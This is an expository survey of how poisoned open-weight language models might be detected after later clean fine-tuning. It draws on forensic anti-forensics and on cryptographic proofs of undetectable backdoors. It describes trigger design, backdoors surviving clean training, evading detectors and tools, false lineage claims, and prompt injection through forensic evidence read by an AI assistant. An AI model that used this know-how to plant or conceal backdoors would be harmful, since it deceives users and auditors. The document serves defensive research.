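# Detecting poisoning in open-weight models after later clean fine-tuning

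## How a poisoned model is made, cleaned and passed on

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters anyone can download, run, inspect and train further. People adapt a published model to a narrower job and upload the result to a public hub, and others build it into products without having trained any part of it. Poisoning exploits this chain: someone adds training examples that teach the model something its users do not want, then publishes the weights. Before publication, someone may also train the poisoned model on harmless data, which can weaken the unwanted behaviour, obscure the evidence of it, or have little effect on either. An examiner who receives the published file has to work out which of these happened.

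The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes data poisoning, where an adversary controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples and then publishes it does both.

### Weights, tokens and the residual stream

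A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in many matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and running the model mostly means multiplying vectors by these matrices. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Hardly any single weight has a meaning a person could look up, so inspecting a model is much harder than reading a program's source code.

Text enters the model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokens are whole words and others are pieces of words. One small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and its tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":".

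The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix multiplication and adds its output back in. After six layers, the vector at "ledger" is the embedding of "ledger" plus the outputs of those six layers, including information carried over from "Qu" and "artz".

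*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sorts a model's matrices into readers, which take the residual stream as input, and writers, which put a layer's output back into it. Changes in the readers are a natural place to look for a learned response to some phrase, and changes in the writers for the resulting behaviour. A method that inspects only one group will miss a fine-tune that altered only the other.

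### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A hospital might train a general model on three thousand discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Anyone with both versions of the model can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the weight difference, which contains every change that fine-tuning made to the weights.

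Many developers train far fewer numbers by using the method in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting two of the attention matrices in each layer at rank 4.

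A developer can publish the small adapter on its own, or add BA to W and publish the merged matrix, which looks ordinary. An examiner who has the base model can still recover BA, apart from rounding, by subtracting the base weights, and a matrix of rank 8 is easy to recognise. Full fine-tuning after the merge adds another update, usually of full rank. Subtraction then gives the sum of the two updates, and the examiner can no longer tell which part came from the adapter.

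### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Khilar builds a simple example in which a model answers questions about capital cities, and users often suggest a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Quito"). Normally the model corrects them. In the poisoned training data, an eighth of the examples begin with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model agrees with anyone who types the phrase, even if their answer is wrong, and gives everyone else the correct capital.

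Triggers can be ordinary words, styles or topics. In *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) use the word "pls", prompts phrased in Gen-Z slang, and prompts about a famous person. One model that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the models operate software tools. The trigger can be a network address in a certain range, and the hidden behaviour can be a bank transfer. An examiner who searched only for strange phrases would miss most of these triggers.

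The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears. Khilar measures it on 96 prompts; if the model gave in to the user on 48 of them, the rate would be 0.50. A high rate alone doesn't show that the behaviour is hidden, because ordinary testing would catch a model that misbehaves on 95% of triggered inputs and 90% of all others. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves properly (about 0.88 for Khilar's models). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often the model still behaves normally when the input contains a phrase that resembles the trigger.

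Only someone who knows the trigger can compute an attack success rate. Researchers can report this rate because they planted the backdoor themselves, but an examiner with a suspect model doesn't have it.

### One model in four stages

Take an invented model called Tern. A university trains it for general use and publishes it. This is the clean base, with weights W₀.

A freelance developer fine-tunes Tern into a bookkeeping assistant on 10,000 examples. In 300 of them, an invoice contains the words "amber quarter" and the assistant approves payment without the usual checks. This produces the poisoned version, W₁. The developer then trains W₁ on another 20,000 bookkeeping exchanges, all harmless, to produce the further-trained version, W₂. Finally, the developer merges any adapters, perhaps stores the weights at lower precision to save space, and uploads the published version, W₃, as TernBooks.

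The examiner nearly always has W₃, and often has W₀ too because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, many base models are public. W₁ and W₂ normally stay on the developer's machines.

Write P for the change that the poisoned fine-tuning made and C for the change that the clean training made afterwards. Leaving rounding aside,

W₃ − W₀ = P + C.

The examiner can compute the sum of the weight changes from poisoning and clean training, but can't observe either change directly. Suppose one weight was 0.412 in the base model, 0.419 after the poisoning and 0.415 after the clean training. The examiner finds a difference of 0.003 and can't tell from it whether the weight rose by 0.007 and then fell by 0.004, or rose once by 0.003. Billions of weights together may still show a pattern, and detection by weight difference looks for the pattern of the poisoning change, P, in the sum.

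C also depends on P, since the clean training starts from the poisoned weights. This training will counteract whatever in P spoils the answers to harmless questions. If "amber quarter" never occurs in the harmless data, there may be very little to counteract.

Subtraction can also miss poison. If someone had poisoned Tern before the university published it, the poison would be in both W₀ and W₃ and would largely cancel.

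### Where the clean data comes in

Clean data can enter this history in three situations, and a finding about one of them may be false of another.

Clean examples can be mixed into the poisoned run itself, between W₀ and W₁. An attacker needs some of them to make the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues train on triggered instructions with the unwanted answers, the same instructions without the trigger and with normal answers, and general-purpose instructions. The untriggered copies tie the behaviour to the trigger. Adding more clean data dilutes the poison less than one might expect. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

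Mixing unrelated data into fine-tuning can reduce the evidence of what a model was trained on more than it weakens the trained behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activations of fine-tuned and base models on unrelated web text and could often tell what the fine-tuning had been about. When they mixed unrelated data into the training, most of that trace disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned the intended material less well. Their models were trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking, and had no triggers, so the study suggests that mixing might also hide backdoors but didn't test this. It also didn't test whether the same unrelated data would have this effect in a separate, later fine-tuning run.

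In the second situation the attacker adds clean training after the poisoning, as the developer of TernBooks did. Because the attacker knows the trigger, they can test whether the backdoor still works and publish only a version in which it does. An average survival rate over many experiments will therefore understate what an attacker who keeps trying can achieve. Khilar tested applying clean training to a part of the network that would otherwise have looked suspiciously untouched. All twenty GPT-2-medium models kept their backdoors, but one Qwen2.5 model lost its backdoor entirely. In computer forensics, work of this kind is called anti-forensics, meaning deliberate action to destroy, hide, forge or discredit evidence before an investigation.

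In the third situation, a small firm downloads TernBooks without suspecting that it is poisoned, trains it on its own invoices and republishes it. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors can persist through such use. In one test in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the attack success rate fell to about 40% while accuracy on the new task stayed normal, so a routine performance check would not have revealed the backdoor.

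An examiner may be unable to tell from the weights alone whether the attacker or the firm did the clean training, because the examiner sees P + C in both cases. The cases differ in who is responsible. If the firm did the clean training, the model is uploaded under the name of somebody who did nothing wrong. Some users also fine-tune a model because they suspect a backdoor and hope to remove it. Huang and colleagues study this defence, which an examiner can treat as another kind of later training.

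### Four separate questions

An examiner can ask whether the hidden behaviour survives clean fine-tuning, whether the model contains a readable trace of the poisoning, whether anyone can name the trigger, and whether anyone can date the poisoning or attribute it to a person. The examiner can infer little about the others from a yes to one of these questions.

A trace of a backdoor can remain in a model after the behaviour is gone. Huang and colleagues took a model that made a bank transfer when it encountered a certain network address and trained it until it responded to that address normally. Words connected with the trigger were still among the ten tokens that some intermediate layers most strongly promoted. The researchers display this result for only one model, and they calibrated their instrument on the backdoor's own training data, which an examiner would not normally have. In a model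 whose backdoor still worked, Khilar reset every inspected weight to its base value and the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the readable trace accompanied the backdoor but was not what made it work.

Finding a trace of poisoning does not necessarily reveal the trigger. If examining a model turns up an unusual number of words about whales, the examiner has found the behaviour but still doesn't know what sets it off. A search can also turn up a trigger phrase in a model that has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained harmless models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. Their method for finding triggers ranked the phrase just as high in the harmless models. A phrase recovered from the weights is therefore only a candidate until someone prompts the model with it and checks the response.

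Determining when a model was poisoned, and by whom, requires the most information. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all training updates, and that sum does not record the order of the updates. The weights also do not identify who ran the training unless someone added a signature. Even an examiner who recovers the full phrase "amber quarter" and confirms that it works cannot tell from the final weights whether the freelance developer or the small firm introduced it.

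### What an examiner may hold

How far an examiner gets with any of the four questions depends heavily on the material at hand.

| Material | Why it matters | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model's weights | The examiner can run the model, measure its activations and inspect every matrix | Running it means executing something under suspicion |
| Base model | Subtraction leaves only what later training changed | The publisher may not name it, or it may itself contain the poison |
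| Clean controls | They show what ordinary fine-tuning of the same base looks like | Somebody has to train them, and they may not resemble the suspect's training |
| Training data | The examiner can search for the poisoned examples directly | The attacker may have deleted it or never released it |
| Intermediate checkpoints | They narrow down when a behaviour appeared | Many developers keep only the last one |
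| A suspected behaviour | It turns an open-ended search into a test for one thing | A wrong guess misses the backdoor |

Clean controls, which are models fine-tuned in the same way without the poison, help separate the effects of poisoning from properties of the base model. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model and ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly each weight difference acted on each token. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, so most of what looked distinctive about a fine-tune came from the base. The trigger stood out only in a comparison with several clean fine-tunes, and five were enough. An examiner can train controls like these. Petrowitsch and colleagues used stricter controls, which contain the trigger without the backdoor, but only someone who already knows the trigger can build them.

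Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published theirs along with the code and the internal state of the training process. Souly and colleagues could therefore restart training from the halfway point and watch a backdoor form. With a similar series of checkpoints for TernBooks, an examiner who knew the trigger could test each one and find between which two checkpoints the backdoor began to work.

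Published detection methods assume the examiner has access to different things. Khilar assumes access to the suspect model's weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes, but no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Hughes and colleagues assume the examiner has the weights and a feared behaviour to look for, but neither the training data nor a trusted base model, arguing that real auditors often lack both. Huang and colleagues assume the defender has only the published model. A success rate from one of these settings is therefore a poor guide to the others, and a method that depends on subtracting a model can't be used when nobody knows which model to subtract.

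## What computer forensics knows about hiding evidence

Computer forensics is the recovery and analysis of digital traces for use as evidence. *Arriving at an anti-forensics consensus* (Harris, 2006) found no general framework for studying attempts to frustrate that work, and proposed one. It defines anti-forensics as any attempt to compromise "the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process". The definition covers usefulness because an intruder can make a server log less useful as evidence by inserting false entries, even though the log is still available.

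Whether an act counts as anti-forensics can depend on why somebody did it. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 publications and concluded that intent is part of the concept. Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, use a wider definition that includes privacy tools not designed to obstruct an investigation. Under the stricter definition, training TernBooks on harmless invoices is anti-forensics when the freelance developer does it to obscure the poison, but not when the small firm later trains the model on its own invoices.

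Schneider and colleagues also argue that encryption has become too common to count as anti-forensics in general. Fine-tuning published models is similarly common, so signs of later clean training give an examiner little reason for suspicion.

### The classes, with examples from disks and logs

Schneider and colleagues report Harris's classes as destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Rogers's slides from the same year, *Anti-Forensics*, list data hiding, artifact wiping, trail obfuscation (laying confusing or false tracks) and attacks on the forensic process and its tools. The two lists overlap heavily, but two main classes that matter for models appear in only one list each. Harris's includes eliminating the sources of evidence, so that it is never created, and Rogers's includes attacks on forensic tools.

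Destroying evidence usually means overwriting it. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk until something else takes the space, so a wiping program writes zeros or random bytes over them. According to Garfinkel's *Anti-Forensics* (2007), one pass is enough on most modern drives, and the hard part is deciding what to overwrite. Wiping the whole disk attracts attention, but wiping a single file can leave pieces of it in the journal, where some file systems record changes as they make them.

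Hidden data stays on the disk, somewhere the examiner is unlikely to look. Garfinkel describes one tool that puts data in blocks the file system has labelled as damaged. TrueCrypt, an encryption program, lets a user place one encrypted volume inside another. A user under interrogation can give up the outer password, which opens a decoy containing moderately interesting files.

An attacker can also avoid creating evidence. Garfinkel's example is someone who starts a library computer from a CD with its own operating system, attacks other machines from it, and then switches it off. The library computer's disk holds no trace of the attack. Ordinary settings can also limit what is recorded, though to a lesser degree. By default, Windows Vista did not record when a user last opened a file.

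Forgery replaces a true record with a false one. The program Timestomp rewrites the dates that Windows keeps for each file, so an examiner can no longer put the intruder's actions in order. Photographs offer a closer parallel to models. Each camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern in its pictures, which investigators use to match a picture to a camera. Schneider and colleagues describe work by Dafale and Naskar, who replaced one camera's pattern in an image with another's, so that the image matched the second camera better than the one that took it.

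Attacks on forensic tools exploit how the tools work. Garfinkel describes a compressed file of 43,374 bytes that expands to four terabytes and can exhaust the resources of a program that tries to open it. The forensic program EnCase treated any file as executable if its name ended in ".exe" and its contents began with "MZ". An attacker could disguise a text file as a program, and an examiner who had told EnCase to skip programs would never search it. Rogers warns that more automated tools are more open to attack.

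Conlan and colleagues extended Rogers's classes and sorted 308 anti-forensic tools into them. They counted 153 that hide data (127 of these by encryption), 113 that wipe it, 38 that obscure a trail and only four that attack forensic tools. The research papers reviewed by Schneider and colleagues were distributed differently, with 42 on falsification, the most common topic, and 25 on attacks on tools or methods. Neither count measures what criminals do, since Conlan and colleagues found their tools by searching the web for popular software, and Schneider and colleagues counted papers.

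### How investigators reply

Wiping tools leave their own traces. Conlan and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Matthew Geiger tested commercial wiping packages. Every package missed some recoverable data and left a fingerprint that identified the package. Schneider and colleagues review more recent work that uses machine learning to recognise wiped areas of a disk and identify the tool. Evidence of wiping can matter legally even if the data is gone. Garfinkel reports a 2006 US appeals court ruling against a man who had run a secure-deletion program on a computer he was no longer authorised to use. A fingerprint shows that someone wiped data, and perhaps which tool they used, but not what the data contained.

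Investigators also look for copies that the attacker could not reach. A company can send its log entries to a separate machine, so that an intruder who controls the first machine can't rewrite the copies. The company has to set this up before the intrusion.

Forgers get caught when they change one record and overlook another. The Windows file system NTFS keeps two sets of dates for each file. In *catch me, if you can…*, a 2005 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Foster and Liu suggested checking whether the first set was older than the second, which would point to tampering. They also covered how an attacker might alter the second set. The check therefore works best against people who don't know about it. Poisoning detectors have the same problem with adaptive attackers, who train a model to defeat a known detector.

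Some attacks stop working when developers fix the tools. Hiding data in damaged blocks worked against The Coroner's Toolkit, which did not examine those blocks, but failed against its successor, The Sleuth Kit, which did.

### The same classes in model weights

Later clean fine-tuning is the closest counterpart to wiping, but it is much weaker. A wiping program replaces each byte with an unrelated value, whereas fine-tuning starts from the poisoned weights and often changes them only slightly.

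An attacker who still wants to use a backdoor also has to remove the evidence of it while keeping it working. A person wiping a disk usually doesn't have this problem, because an incriminating file is often left over from a completed crime and its owner can do without it. An attacker who has finished with the backdoor can remove it too, and *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies image-model backdoors that an attacker erases after use. With an open-weight model, though, anyone who downloaded the earlier version still has it.

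Some evidence suggests that erasure leaves marks in weights, as it does on disks. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) examines image generators from which someone has deliberately removed a concept. Its method, TRACER, compares the weights before and after removal and identifies the missing concepts, without generating an image or knowing which removal algorithm was used. This goes further than Geiger's fingerprints, which show only that something was erased. But TRACER needs the model from just before the erasure. For TernBooks that would be the poisoned version, W₁, which the developer never released. Subtracting the clean base gives only the combined change, P + C. The erasures TRACER detects are also targeted, whereas fine-tuning on 20,000 harmless bookkeeping exchanges has no single target.

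A trigger reveals a model's hidden behavior roughly as the second password to a TrueCrypt volume reveals its hidden files. Anyone who tests TernBooks without the words "amber quarter" sees only the decoy, a competent bookkeeping assistant. Garfinkel argues that disk forensics tools can expose most hidden data by checking a file system against its normal layout and reporting anything unusual. But nobody has a comparable specification for the weights of a healthy language model, and clean controls are only a partial substitute.

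An attacker can avoid leaving evidence in two ways. One is to keep no training logs, data or checkpoints, which takes no skill and which many honest developers also do. The other is to train in a way that leaves less for a detector to find, as Minder and colleagues did by mixing in unrelated data. The comparison with the library computer only partly holds here, because that attacker could leave the disk untouched by carrying out the attack elsewhere. A backdoor trained into a model consists of changes to its weights, so the attacker can only try to make those changes look like the result of ordinary training.

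A false claim about a model's ancestry is the counterpart to forgery. A publisher can name the wrong base model, and an examiner who believes the claim will subtract the wrong weights. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, add that an adversary can publish a new model under a trusted provider's name. Statistical tests can check such claims, but *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for giving no guarantee about how often they name a false ancestor. Like planted evidence on a disk, a false ancestor can make an innocent developer look responsible.

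Attacks on forensic tools carry over most directly. EnCase's rule about the letters "MZ" was a shortcut that worked until someone exploited it, and a backdoor detector that relies on one known feature of poisoned weights is open to the same kind of attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, expect adversaries to design backdoors that evade inspection and poisoning that resists attribution. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that older anti-forensics did not involve a reader that treats evidence as instructions. An investigator's AI assistant may do this, so an examiner who asks a language model to read a suspect model's outputs takes on that risk.

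### Where the analogy breaks down

Programs leave many records on a disk for their own purposes, and examiners look for tampering by checking whether those records agree. Model weights have no timestamps, and nothing in them corresponds to the second set of dates that NTFS keeps for each file. The date on a model file shows when someone saved or uploaded it, which may be long after the poisoning. A publisher who lies about when the training took place therefore has few records to keep consistent with the lie.

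Lying about how a model was trained is riskier. Suppose the publisher of TernBooks states that the only change to the base was a rank-8 adapter. If subtracting the base's weights from the model's leaves a full-rank difference far larger than rounding could explain, the statement is false or the publisher has named the wrong base. The old method of looking for contradictions still works here, but it needs a specific claim to test. A contradiction also doesn't prove that the publisher lied, since a developer may have forgotten a training run or copied the description from another model.

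Weights also contain no equivalent of a deleted file. An examiner can sometimes recover a deleted document from a disk word for word, because the file system removed only the reference to it and left the contents in place. A model doesn't store its training examples as separate objects. Each example contributed to updates that the optimiser added to a shared set of parameters.

These shared parameters are probably the largest difference. Writing a new file changes particular sectors of a disk, and evidence in the other sectors survives intact. A step of full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those the backdoor depends on. Low-rank adapters confine the change to fewer numbers, but a step can still change all of them. The examiner therefore can't expect to find an undisturbed remnant, and the attacker can't clean one area and know that the rest is unaffected. When Khilar reset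 the inspected weights, the backdoor survived, which shows how poorly the idea of a location fits backdoors.

File fingerprints are less useful too. Investigators keep libraries of hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to recognise known software at once. Conlan and colleagues computed 2,780 hashes from the installation files of anti-forensic tools and found only 423 of them in the US reference library. A library of poisoned models would have a worse problem than gaps, because further training would change a model's hash but might leave the backdoor in place. A matching hash proves that an examiner has the genuine base model, but not that the model is harmless.

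Attribution is harder than with ordinary malicious software. Investigators can sometimes link a program to its author through coding style, but Edwards and colleagues note that a model file contains none of the code its programmer wrote. Evidence that identifies a person is more likely to be on that person's computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) studies the traces that programs for running language models leave on a machine. If investigators seize the computer on which someone trained TernBooks, ordinary disk forensics may recover the data, the logs or even W₁, which an examiner with only the published file cannot do.

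In some respects, the examiner of a model is better off. Published weights don't decay and can be copied without loss. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of AI evidence by how quickly they disappear, and place weights as the second most stable, after training data and lineage. Examiners can also prompt, alter or further train copies of the suspect model as often as they like. The lesson about surviving copies applies particularly well, because a third party's early download of a model may preserve a version that its publisher has since replaced.

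### What AI forensics asks of evidence

AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems after something has gone wrong. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) offered the first working definition of the field and noted that the taxonomy of Conlan and colleagues did not cover AI. Schneider and colleagues, who searched the literature up to July 2024, still found no anti-forensics papers on the investigation of AI systems. The standards below are therefore mostly proposals adapted from other kinds of digital evidence, and few people have tried them on a poisoned model.

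Baggili and Behzadan start from the *Daubert* test, which US federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Judges consider whether the procedure has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and submitted to peer review, and is accepted by the relevant scientific community. For a backdoor detector, meeting the first two criteria requires trials on models whose history the researchers know, with separate error rates for missed backdoors and for false alarms on clean models. Edwards and colleagues add that investigators handling evidence should show that the data has not changed since collection, document all known errors, get consistent results when they repeat the analysis, and have enough relevant experience.

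Dehghantanha and Homayoun turn such demands into a procedure. They want investigators to hash and sign weights and datasets, save checkpoints, record lineage and document who handled each item. They also ask for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between a harmful behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it. For a downloaded model, a hash and a careful record of the test settings provide much of this link. The link is harder to establish for a hosted model because its provider may change it between the incident and the investigation.

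Dehghantanha and Homayoun are cautious about what a finding can prove. They describe weight comparison, activation probing and backdoor checks as "forensic indicators rather than automatic proof of causality", and want investigators to consider that a model may have caused harm without any attack. Their running example is an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples and reports high confidence. A regulator who sees only outputs reports low confidence. The TernBooks examiner falls between them, with full access to the weights but no access to the training data that the provider used to find the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that their procedure has not yet been tested on a collection of real investigations.

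Research on text watermarks, statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-generated, illustrates how demanding these standards are in practice. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking methods against the *Daubert* factors and a US guide to digital forensics. The detectors for the three methods recognised nine, five and six of 30 unaltered watermarked texts each. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 98.3% to 100% of the texts that had initially passed. The tests used small or mid-sized models and an open-source version of Google's method, so these rates may not hold for the systems that companies deploy.

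Under Tamim and Khan's scoring system, a method can earn up to 60 points for qualities such as documentation, peer review and repeatability. One method reached the threshold for conditional approval even though it missed 83% of the unaltered texts and failed to detect the rest once they were paraphrased. A backdoor detector could do well on a similar checklist and still be useless after later clean training. They also repeated their experiments with the same random seeds and got identical files. As they acknowledge, this confirms that the computation is repeatable but adds no independent sample.

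The number of clean controls limits what an examiner can claim about false alarms. If a detector flags TernBooks and raises no alarm on five clean fine-tunes of the same base, the examiner can rule out only false-alarm rates above about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. A detector with a 45% rate would still raise no alarm on any of the five about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean models with no alarms. That limit applies only to fine-tunes that resemble those 300, so an honest developer's model trained on unusual data could still trigger the detector.

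## What theory says can and cannot be detected in the weights

An examiner could learn more about false alarms by testing more clean controls, but this would not help against every backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the weights will reveal. Whether someone could hide such a backdoor in a model like TernBooks depends on what the attacker can do, and most of the proofs assume an attacker who can do much more than train the model on poisoned examples.

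### What "undetectable" means

The proofs use a game in which a referee gives an examiner all the weights of a model that is either honestly made or backdoored, without saying which. The examiner applies a test that either flags the model or doesn't. The test's advantage is the probability that it flags a backdoored model minus the probability that it flags an honest one. For example, a test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.8, while a test that flags half of each has an advantage of zero and is no better than guessing.

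A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in feasible time has an advantage close to zero. A running time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The weights may contain full evidence of the backdoor, much as an encrypted message contains its text, but nobody could extract that evidence in feasible time.

Statistical undetectability is stronger than computational undetectability because it holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. The honest and backdoored processes produce nearly the same distribution over models, so any test has only a small advantage in telling them apart. The largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

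Both definitions depend on which honest process the examiner compares against. A backdoored model might be indistinguishable from one kind of clean model but very different from another.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first proofs of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their attacker uses a secret key to alter any input slightly so that a classifier's answer changes. In their example, a company trains a loan classifier for a bank and then sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

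One of their constructions works on any model. The attacker adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, takes over the output. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so a person who can only query the model will never find an input on which it misbehaves. The guarantee doesn't extend to open weights. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can inspect the checking circuit directly.

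Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from an examiner who has the weights and the training data, but only in networks with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. In the first version, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a vector of normally distributed random numbers and b is a random shift. The attacker trains the network normally, except for drawing each g so that its dot product with a secret vector s is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding s to the input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classifier's answer.

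To detect this, an examiner would have to distinguish the altered vectors from ordinary random ones without knowing s. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method for doing so would also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, and through it certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or lattices, that underlie much modern cryptography. A second version uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its undetectability depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random points are slightly more spread out along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, though cryptographers have studied the lattice problems intensively.

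A practical weakness of these backdoors is that the attacker adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can subtract one from the other to get the vector and use the backdoor.

### Against unlimited computing power

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the stronger property for networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random m × n matrix A, which compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

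The attacker picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, and draws A so that Az is almost zero. The rest of the network then receives nearly the same values for the inputs x and x + z, although the two inputs are far apart. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two very different images as a match. This differs from the kind of backdoor in TernBooks, where a trigger switches on a behaviour the attacker chose.

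If a model's first layer compresses n numbers to m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to a hundred, that is about 0.01. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every possibility, but honestly drawn matrices of this shape also contain such vectors, so finding one proves very little. The attacker's privilege is knowing one without having to search. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that distinguishes backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage of roughly √(m/n). This is far more than cryptographers normally tolerate, and an examiner with many models from the same trainer could combine the results.

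The hidden-weight constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues both require the attacker to choose the random numbers that a network starts with. The developer of TernBooks started from Tern's published weights. If the developer had replaced the first layer, subtracting Tern's weights from those of TernBooks would have exposed the change. The university that trained Tern could have planted a backdoor this way if Tern had a suitable architecture.

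### Backdoors in pretrained models

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, work with models that someone else has already trained. Their attack applies to image classifiers, including vision transformers, and changes only the fully connected layers at the end. In each of these layers the attacker picks some columns of the weight matrix and replaces each column w with

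w + η + ξs.

Here η is random noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, ξ is a random number with variance σ², and s is a secret unit vector with only k non-zero entries out of d. The attacker also designs a faint image pattern that pushes the model's internal representation along s, and the altered columns carry this signal to the attacker's chosen class.

The honest model in the game is the original with the noise but without the secret vector, w + η. Distinguishing it from the model with the secret vector is exactly the sparse PCA problem. Researchers believe this is infeasible when k is at most about √d and the ratio σ²/τ² is small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is the number of altered columns. Having the original weights doesn't help, because subtracting w leaves the same problem.

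I̶n̶ practice the weak point is the choice of honest model.

An examiner who subtracts the base model's weights and finds independent noise in a few columns of the last layers, with everything else unchanged, has good reason to be suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce that pattern. This is true even if the examiner can't prove that a secret vector lies under the noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy model makes essentially the same predictions as the clean original, so a sound detector must not flag it. That is fair if the examiner must prove a backdoor, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to install the model, since hardly any honest developer would publish a model altered this way.

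Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on nine combinations of model and dataset. It succeeded on 60.8% to 99.6% of triggered images, and three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. One detector reached an advantage of 0.5 on two of the combinations, though with only ten pairs of models in each. They leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language.

Others have built cryptographic backdoors for language models, with weaker or less practical guarantees. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss one based on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code hides how it works. This approach is very inefficient, and even the models without a backdoor in the proof have to contain scrambled circuits. Draguns and colleagues build cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. According to their abstract, these backdoors are not completely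 undetectable to someone who has the weights.

### Further gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, so the majority vote stays the same. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight separately, so it is zero everywhere, whatever the training data or objective. The rebuilt network computes the same function as the original, including any backdoor, and is only a few times larger.

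The proof uses units that output 0 or 1, whereas a language model outputs graded probabilities. The trick would also be easy to notice, because a firm fine-tuning the model on its own invoices would see no effect, and an examiner could see the three copies.

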